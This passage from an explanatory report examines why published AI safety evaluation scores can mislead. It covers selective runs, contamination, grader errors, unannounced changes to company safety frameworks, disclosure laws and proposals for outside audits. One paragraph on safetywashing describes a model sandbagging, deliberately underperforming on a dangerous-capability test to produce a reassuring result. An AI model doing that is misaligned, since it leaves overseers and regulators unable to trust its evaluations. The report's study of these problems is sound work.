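LMArena's stronger reply is that the site keeps collecting votes after a model's release, so a score that was high by luck moves back towards the model's true score. After the criticism, LMArena promised to mark a score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. It also argues that helping developers find their best model is a legitimate use of the site. That argument is reasonable when the variants really differ.

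A fixed safety test has no stream of new votes to correct a score, so the 7.9% in the example would stay in the system card. A developer can avoid this problem by using one set of runs to choose a model and publishing the result of a fresh set, which would again average 10% if the variants were equally safe.

The two sides also disagree about whether the arrangement was secret. LMArena says that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit variants. Singh and colleagues saw no private models from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew they could test several at once. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and LMArena was defending its own product. But LMArena is right that the 112% improvement mentioned earlier came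 from a separate test of 500 questions with an LLM judge, not from votes on the site.

In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025), a regular user of these rankings, wanted each top score to carry a note listing how many variants the developer had tested and the scores of those it didn't release. This would help him judge how credible the score was. For a safety result, the number of runs alone would be very useful. A reader who knew that 7.9% was the lowest of ten independent runs could add back about two points.

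### When silence is bad news

Economists have also studied what a reader should infer from the omission itself. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published similar arguments about sellers who know more than buyers about the quality of their goods.

Suppose four developers have run the same safety test, and their models' failure rates are 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%. Readers know the four rates but not which developer has which. If nobody publishes, readers assume the average of 9.25% for everyone, so the developers with 2% and 5% gain by publishing. Readers then know that the two silent developers average 15%, so the one with 10% publishes too. Only the developer with 20% has nothing to gain, and readers can infer its result from its silence.

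This works only under strict conditions. Every developer must have run the test, and readers must know that it did. Publishing must be free and safe, and false results must be either impossible to publish or easy to expose. Readers must also agree on what a good result is, notice when a result is missing, and then assume the worst.

In AI, most of these conditions hold only partly. Readers usually can't tell whether a developer ran a test, since Reuel and colleagues found no developer that admitted skipping one. Some results are dangerous to publish, and a small team may lack the time to write up its results. Readers also may not respond as the argument requires. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites several studies in which certification labels had no effect on trust, possibly because people didn't understand them. If people don't respond to a label, they probably won't respond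 to its absence either.

A weaker form of the argument holds, because silence is evidence of a bad result whenever developers are more likely to publish good ones. Suppose 70% of safety results are good, and developers publish 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. The first two rows of the table show what happens to 1,000 results. In the last two rows, lawyers, security staff or deadlines block half of those publications for reasons unrelated to the results.

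| | Good results | Bad results | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 630 | 90 | 87.5% |
| Not published | 70 | 210 | 25% |
| Published, after half are blocked | 315 | 45 | 87.5% |
| Not published, after half are blocked | 385 | 255 | 60% |

In the first case, silence lowers the chance of a good result from 70% to 25%, and a reader should be seriously worried. In the second, it lowers the chance only to 60%. Developers prefer good news equally in both cases, but innocent reasons for silence are much more common in the second. A developer that withholds a result for security reasons therefore benefits from saying so, provided it also says so when its results are good.

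The same reasoning applies to missing details about method, where earlier sections found low disclosure rates. When almost everyone omits a detail, as with direct contamination in system cards, the omission reveals little about any one tester, but reporting it is strong evidence of care. Suppose 70% of results are sound, and that testers omit their contamination checks from 95% of sound results and 99% of unsound ones. An omission then lowers the chance that a result is sound only from 70% to 69%, while reporting the checks raises it to 92%.

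These percentages are invented, because nobody has measured how often AI developers hold back bad results. Some evidence from other sciences links openness with care. *How open science helps researchers succeed* cites research in which papers with shared data had fewer reporting errors than papers whose data were unavailable. It suggests that careful data management may explain both the sharing and the lower number of errors. If so, requiring everyone to share data would make sharing a weaker sign of care, although it would also make more errors possible to find.

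### How far a gap could move the result

An omission leaves the reader without a fact, even if it reveals nothing about the tester's motives. The invented system card from earlier sections reported harmful answers to 10% of 500 prompts. For each kind of omission, the table gives one thing the reader might not know and what the true rate would be if it were true.

| Missing fact | What the gap might hide | True rate of harmful answers |
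|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | The developer published the lowest of ten | About 12% |
| Contamination | The model had trained on 30% of the prompts and failed none of those | About 14% on new prompts |
| The grader's errors | It catches 60% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones | About 15% |
| The grader's errors | It catches 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones | About 7% |
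| The evaluator's funding | The developer is a major customer | No way to calculate it |

A worse grader or heavier contamination would move the rate further than these examples do. The examples also don't all move it in the same direction, so a reader who always assumed the worst would sometimes be unfair to the model. But gaps can add up, and if the first three possibilities were all true, the rate on new prompts would be about 27%.

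Whether that matters depends on the decision. A company choosing a chatbot for its staff might accept anything below 30%, so it could accept the result despite all three of those gaps. A regulator with a limit of 11% could not accept it with even one of them. The same missing fact can therefore be trivial for one reader and decisive for another, which a single score for a document's transparency can't show.

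Defective tasks are harder to fit into such a table because they can move a result in either direction and by any amount. Readers who have the tasks can look for defects, but otherwise any estimate of how far off the result could be is mostly guesswork.

### Open and wrong, closed and right

Transparency is no substitute for a good test, because publishing everything makes a result reproducible at most. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes three properties that people often confuse. A result is reproducible if someone else gets the same numbers from the same data, robust if it still holds after reasonable changes to the analysis, and replicable if a new study finds the same thing. The guidelines warn that a result can be reproducible without being robust or replicable.

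Eriksson and colleagues cite two ways a well-documented safety score could mislead. First, some research finds that scores on some safety benchmarks rise strongly with a model's general ability. A developer could publish every prompt and answer from such a benchmark and still present a more capable model as a safer one, which critics call safetywashing. Second, a model could sandbag, meaning it performs below its ability on a test. In a test of dangerous skills, this would produce a reassuring result even if the testers had documented their prompts, harness and grader perfectly.

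Disclosure can also be selective, since developers choose which tests to describe in detail and may write most about those that went well. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, reviewed 373 studies and treated system cards separately from them. They accept a card as good evidence of the procedure a developer says it followed, but not as independent evidence that its model is safer than others. They also examined ten models, and reported capability, behaviour and disclosure separately because a combined score would let a developer offset a dangerous model with good documentation.

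A result with little supporting information may still be correct. A government institute that keeps its questions about dangerous pathogens secret may have written excellent ones and graded the answers carefully. Readers who know the institute's past work, or who have seen other teams reach the same conclusion, have some reason to believe its result.

That still relies on trust in people, and it gives readers no way to find out if the institute was wrong in this case. *Measuring transparency in the social sciences* accepts that every research community relies on trust but argues that relying on trust alone makes a finding less credible. Even a report that keeps every question private can give the number of runs, the grader's error rates and the funding source. An evaluator can't justify withholding these details by saying that the questions are dangerous.

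### When outsiders check a safety result

The best way to find out how much trust a result deserves is to have someone else check it. Chouldechova and colleagues reread prompts, *A Coin Flip for Safety* redid labelling, and OpenZeppelin reviewed EVMbench. Each reported serious problems in one part of an evaluation, but none repeated a developer's whole safety test to see whether the published rate would come out the same.

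They gave reason to trust the published results less but did not provide corrected ones. Calculating a corrected rate usually requires the individual responses.

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks, shows how missing information makes results harder to assess. The researchers checked each benchmark for 15 kinds of failure, for a total of 120 combinations. They first recorded whether each failure was present, then tried to measure its effect on the scores by changing the relevant setting and comparing the results.

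For some failures, the auditors could not make that comparison. Sometimes nobody could reconstruct the original set-up, sometimes the benchmark's software did not expose the setting, and sometimes the comparison required new model outputs that the auditors had not generated. The first two obstacles are gaps in what the benchmark's makers released. Because of those gaps, the auditors could tell that something was wrong but not whether it mattered. This does not help the makers either, since the effect may have been negligible.

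Because outsiders need information to find faults, open evaluations tend to attract more public criticism than closed ones of the same quality. In a private test set, a harmless prompt like the one about dating apps could go unnoticed for years. Readers who only count known faults will therefore favour evaluations that nobody could inspect. It makes more sense to ask how hard competent people have looked for faults and whether they had the material to find them. If several teams have had all the prompts and responses for a year and found only small errors, the result has good evidence behind it. An absence of criticism means very little if people outside the company have seen only a percentage.

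Who designs the check matters too. If an outside team reruns a developer's prompts with the developer's grader and gets 10% again, it has ruled out a typing error or a lucky run, but not bad prompts, a biased grader or contamination, which would affect both runs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) therefore proposes that auditors should be able to set their own measures and criteria, not merely validate the company's chosen approach. For the invented system card, that would mean new prompts, a grader checked against human grading of this model's answers, and a number of runs fixed in advance. If a team working this way also got about 10%, most of the gaps in the original card would no longer matter much.

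## Who requires disclosure, and what follows when it is missing?

Several laws, conferences and company policies now require some disclosure about AI evaluations. Few require the details an outsider needs to check a result, and even fewer penalize omitting them.

Accountability requires a duty to report, someone who can check the report, and a consequence if it is missing or wrong. Stelling, Murray and colleagues point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although the company had promised in its safety framework to share evaluation results. xAI had given itself a duty to report, and anyone could see that the card was missing, but the California law that can fine a developer for breaking its own framework had not yet taken effect.

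### Voluntary templates

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed template for safety tests, a checklist of 28 criteria. It covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological skills that could help someone build a weapon. Many of the criteria concern details discussed earlier, such as the exact model version, the active safeguards, the elicitation, the number of runs and whether anyone compared an automated grader with human graders.

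STREAM also covers how the developer interpreted the score. A report should state what result would have shown that the model was dangerous, how human experts did on the same test, how long staff had to study the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed about what the results meant. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

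In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, three of STREAM's authors (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted at most 23 criteria for any one evaluation, because some criteria are alternatives. The best-documented evaluation in each report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for o3, 11 of 23 for Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

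Of the 23 criteria, 16 were partly met by at least one of the three reports, so each company could improve a good deal by copying its competitors. No report met the other seven, which include giving a sample question, fully describing elicitation and stating what evidence would overturn the conclusion.

In one of their examples, OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, using a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed which version it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation on which version to use, but a reader of OpenAI's report could easily have concluded that a dangerous skill had stopped improving.

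All three reports came out before STREAM, so their scores are only a baseline. To measure uptake, someone would have to score 2026 system cards the same way.

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much shorter form that summarises a model's results. The form lists the languages and types of input tested, the benchmark, metric and prompting method behind each score, the safety results, and any outside risk assessments. Developers would also tell readers how to dispute a result, who would respond and by when. Most templates don't provide for public correction, though it is a mild consequence.

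The researchers filled in three trial cards themselves, so the cards don't show that developers will use the form. The only safety result they found for OLMo 2, an open model, was an average of 80.6 across six datasets, which could hide a very poor score on one of them. They found no safety results for Qwen3-4B-Base, but this is less surprising because a base model has not yet been trained to be a chat assistant. Google mentioned an internal safety review of Gemini Flash 2.0 but gave no findings.

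Evaluation Cards, a separate project with a similar name, tries to avoid making developers fill in forms. Its software, described in *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), collects published scores and benchmark descriptions, matches different names for the same model, and displays what is missing. By June 2026, it covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results.

The database lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test for 96.5% of its combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For the 180 combinations of model and benchmark with results from both the developer and a third party, the developers' entries contained none of these settings, while the third parties' contained 16.6% of them on average.

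These figures describe a database that draws on leaderboards and other collections, so an empty field may mean the software missed a detail in the original paper. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of its documentation fields filled in, but 424 of the 635 benchmarks had no matching record in the source that supplies much of that documentation. The median therefore partly reflects how much of that source the project had collected.

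Developers were the sole source for 0.8% of the database's results on safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% on agent benchmarks. Many of the tests in system cards are private, and a collection built on public benchmarks would miss them, so the low safety figure probably doesn't mean that outsiders repeat nearly every safety test that developers run.

One field lets developers state whether a model or benchmark is still maintained. Nobody had filled it in when the paper appeared, which is a small clue about voluntary uptake. The project gives no grades or pass marks, and its website, run by the EvalEval Coalition, describes an absent field as "a claim not made". This is fair to developers who had a good reason for an omission, but readers must decide what, if anything, should follow from it.

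The audit card for third-party reports and the four-field contamination form described earlier are voluntary too. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a page on a Canadian government website, asks evaluators to document their methods, the system they tested and their sources of error, but following this advice is also voluntary.

### What conferences can enforce

NeurIPS has more leverage than someone who publishes a template because it can reject papers. Authors must complete a checklist that covers, among other things, whether they have released their data and code, described their experimental settings and reported error bars. The organisers can reject a paper without review if it has no checklist. But authors may answer "no" to a question if they explain why, so the checklist mainly requires them to address each point.

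The 2025 rules for the datasets and benchmarks track went further, requiring authors to make their data and code available at submission and to describe their datasets in a standard machine-readable format. The organisers could reject papers that did not comply.

Reviewers can easily check that a required file exists, but checking whether the code reproduces the results or whether the grading rule is fair can take days, and reviewers are volunteers with several papers to read. Wang and colleagues audited a set of benchmarks, many of them from this track, and flagged major faults in about a quarter of the tasks overall. Publication at a conference with disclosure rules is therefore weak evidence that anyone has checked the tasks.

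No one appears to have counted how often NeurIPS reviewers reject a paper because of a checklist answer. The conference also has no authority over system cards, since developers publish those themselves.

### Companies' own safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will test its models for catastrophic risks and what it will do if it finds them. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish these policies. Twelve had done so when Stelling and colleagues assessed them, and six others, including Mistral, had not.

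The research organisation SaferAI scored each company's framework against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Low scores are not surprising, since the industries behind the criteria have had decades to develop their practices, but a company that matched its best competitor on each criterion would have scored 54%.

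Scores for transparency about evaluation results ranged from 0% to 77%. Anthropic scored highest because it promised to share summaries with the public and its staff, and to notify the government if a model needed stronger protection. OpenAI and Microsoft each scored 64%. Google DeepMind scored 43% for "aiming" to inform governments about the most dangerous models, but it did not promise to publish results.

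Anthropic scored 77% on this measure, but all 12 companies scored zero on the part about committing to let outside evaluators write up their findings independently and without suppression. A developer could therefore follow its framework fully and still block a critical third-party report.

These scores measure what companies promise rather than what they do, so a company with careful internal procedures but a vague framework would score badly, while one that ignored its own detailed framework would score well. SaferAI discloses that it helped to write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third with 24%. It published the reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can check whether it scored G42 too generously.

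Companies also write these rules for themselves and can change them. xAI's draft framework set specific limits on dangerous capabilities. According to another assessment that Stelling and colleagues cite, Grok 4 exceeded the limits on cyberattack skills when it came out in July 2025. The final framework, published that August, no longer contained those limits.

### Changes that developers don't announce

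If a company announces every change to its framework, outsiders can at least object. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how often companies do this. He collected the public versions of the 12 frameworks and compared successive versions from seven companies, commitment by commitment. He counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covered, who had to act, what triggered it, how binding it was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a result.

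He then checked whether the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would tell a reader about each change. Some accounts identified only a general class of changes, for example that safeguard requirements had become less prescriptive. Zhu therefore calculated two rates:

strict rate = (unannounced changes + partly announced changes) / all material changes

lenient rate = unannounced changes / all material changes

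The eight revisions that came with an account of the changes contained 392 material changes. Companies did not mention 118 of them (30%, the lenient rate) and only partly announced another 134. Counting both groups gives the strict rate of 64%.

One of the changes missing from OpenAI's 12-item changelog concerned outside evaluation. An early version of its framework promised to "continue to enable external research and government access", but the next version kept only an optional clause on third-party evaluation. Google DeepMind removed the example of a doubling from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, while its announcement described the thresholds as "sharpened".

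The rates leave out xAI, which published four revisions with no account. Those revisions contained 88 material changes. If we count all of them as unannounced, the strict rate rises to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

Zhu also found that about 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them out of the framework. The figure excludes 173 new commitments, so it doesn't show that frameworks became weaker overall. By the strict standard, companies failed to announce 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. In seven of the eight revisions, companies left a larger share of the weakening changes unannounced.

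The lenient rate is more reliable than the strict one. Zhu was the only human coder, and Claude models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks. On a sample, two of those models agreed only moderately with his final codes (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.59 and 0.60) about whether a change was announced, partly announced or unannounced. Most of the disagreements were over whether an announcement was full or partial, which doesn't affect the lenient rate. Anthropic makes Claude and is one of the companies in the study, so an independent human check would be especially useful.

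The results also depend on what counts as one change. When Zhu grouped changes by section of the framework, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

A redline, which marks every difference between two versions, solves most of the problem with little effort. Anthropic published one for five of the seven revisions to its Responsible Scaling Policy, but not for the largest, from version 2.2 to 3.0. That revision made 86 material changes, and the accompanying account omitted 27 of them entirely. Anthropic did explain at length why it had loosened its main commitments, so a reader would have understood the policy's new direction but not everything that had changed.

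### What the laws require

The European Union and California have turned some of these voluntary practices into legal duties. The table gives the main rules on evaluations in the EU's AI Act (as adopted in 2024), its code of practice, and California's SB 53 (as enacted in 2025).

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk | Large developers of the most powerful models |
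| Evaluation details | Methods, criteria, metrics, results and limitations | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and the extent of third-party involvement |
| Who receives them | The EU's AI Office | The public |
| When a framework changes | A changelog explaining how and why, and the new version to the AI Office within five business days | The new version and a justification, published within 30 days |
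| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |
| Start date | August 2025 for the duties, August 2026 for fines | 1 January 2026 |

The EU asks for more detail, but most of it stays with the regulator. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by signing the code of practice. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model, including at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The regulator can check these for harmless prompts or obvious grading mistakes, although five examples would reveal only very common faults. The code asks companies to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk.

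California's law does more for the public because it makes developers publish summaries of their assessments and results, but it requires less overall and has no list of technical details like STREAM's. The sentence in the invented system card about harmful answers to 10% of 500 prompts, plus a short description of the test, might well satisfy the law. It doesn't specifically require the number of runs or the grader's error rates.

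The law sensibly lets developers remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the original for five years. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

Only California's attorney general can seek the fines. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, but that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. This could give companies a reason to write vague frameworks, since a promise to share results "as appropriate" is nearly impossible to break, unlike a promise to publish the number of runs.

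According to Zhu, neither regime requires companies to list each change to a framework. A developer can explain a revision's general purpose and leave readers to find the individual changes. The strict rate of unannounced changes was 60% for revisions before California's law took effect and 67% afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show whether the law had any effect, but there is no sign of improvement. Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list every material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment.

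In June 2026, with California's law in force, xAI published a new version of its framework with 44 material changes, and Zhu found no explanation of them. The revision could test how seriously California takes its existing rule, though Zhu does not allege a violation and the law doesn't define a material modification.

A company can also comply with disclosure requirements and later make its earlier disclosures hard to check. Anthropic's compliance framework, which is separate from its scaling policy, has an itemised changelog covering four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. But the company has removed the three earlier versions from its website, so outsiders cannot check the changelog against them.

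New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). European regulators have been able to impose fines only since August 2026, so they have had little time to build an enforcement record.

The federal government has so far preferred a voluntary accord to a law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An external auditor could check far more than readers of a system card can, but a company that ignores the accord faces no legal penalty.

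### Proposals for outside audits

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, contains the fullest proposal for such checks. Auditors would verify a developer's claims about safety and security using non-public information, including training records, the inner workings of models and interviews with staff. They would examine the whole company as well as individual models, because a model can cause harm inside the company before its release.

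With that access, an auditor could resolve most of the doubts about the invented 10%. They could read all 500 answers, search the training data for the prompts and check the test logs for earlier runs. They could also ask the staff who chose the published result whether they had seen worse results.

The proposal defines four levels of assurance so readers know how much an audit covered. Level 1 matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The proposal recommends level 2, which requires more access and less reliance on the company's statements, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

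An audit's conclusions would also expire when the facts behind them changed. If a developer replaced a model's safeguards a month after an audit, readers would know the old findings no longer applied.

Audits on this scale would be expensive, and few people are qualified to do them. Even running the public code of 31 benchmarks took Chu and colleagues more than 220 hours, and a whole company is much harder to examine. The proposal itself lists rapid growth in the number of auditors, without a loss of quality, among its most urgent challenges. Auditors could limit the cost by examining only a few results in depth, chosen at random after publication. Developers would then have a reason to document every result properly, because they wouldn't know which ones the auditors would pick.

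Companies also worry that auditors could leak trade secrets or details that help attackers. The proposal would let a few auditors read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under strict confidentiality agreements. Company boards, and sometimes regulators, would receive the full report, and the public would get a summary or a redacted version. This would protect secrets, but readers would still have to trust the auditor, which is better than trusting the developer only if the auditor is independent.

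That independence is hard to protect when the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. Financial auditing has the same weakness. After the accounting scandal at Enron, whose auditor also earned large consulting fees from the company, the United States created a public board in 2002 to oversee auditors. The AI proposal calls for a similar body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The proposal would also require auditors to disclose financial ties, impose waiting periods on people who move between audit firms and AI companies, and standardise contracts so that developers can't shop around for a lenient auditor. It recommends urgent work on other ways to pay for audits.

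Auditors could come under pressure from developers even if someone else paid them. According to the proposal, developers can now substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use confidential information. An auditor that needs access to the next model has a reason to accept that influence.

Several of the proposal's authors work for third-party testers such as METR and Apollo Research, which could get more work if audits became routine. These authors also know better than most how developers restrict access.

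An audit has consequences only if others act on it. Under the proposal, insurers would ideally take audits into account, and governments would require them before buying AI systems, especially for health care and defence. Either could refuse to deal with a company that failed an audit or wouldn't allow one. A regulator could go further and fine the company or delay a release, but only if the law gave it that power.
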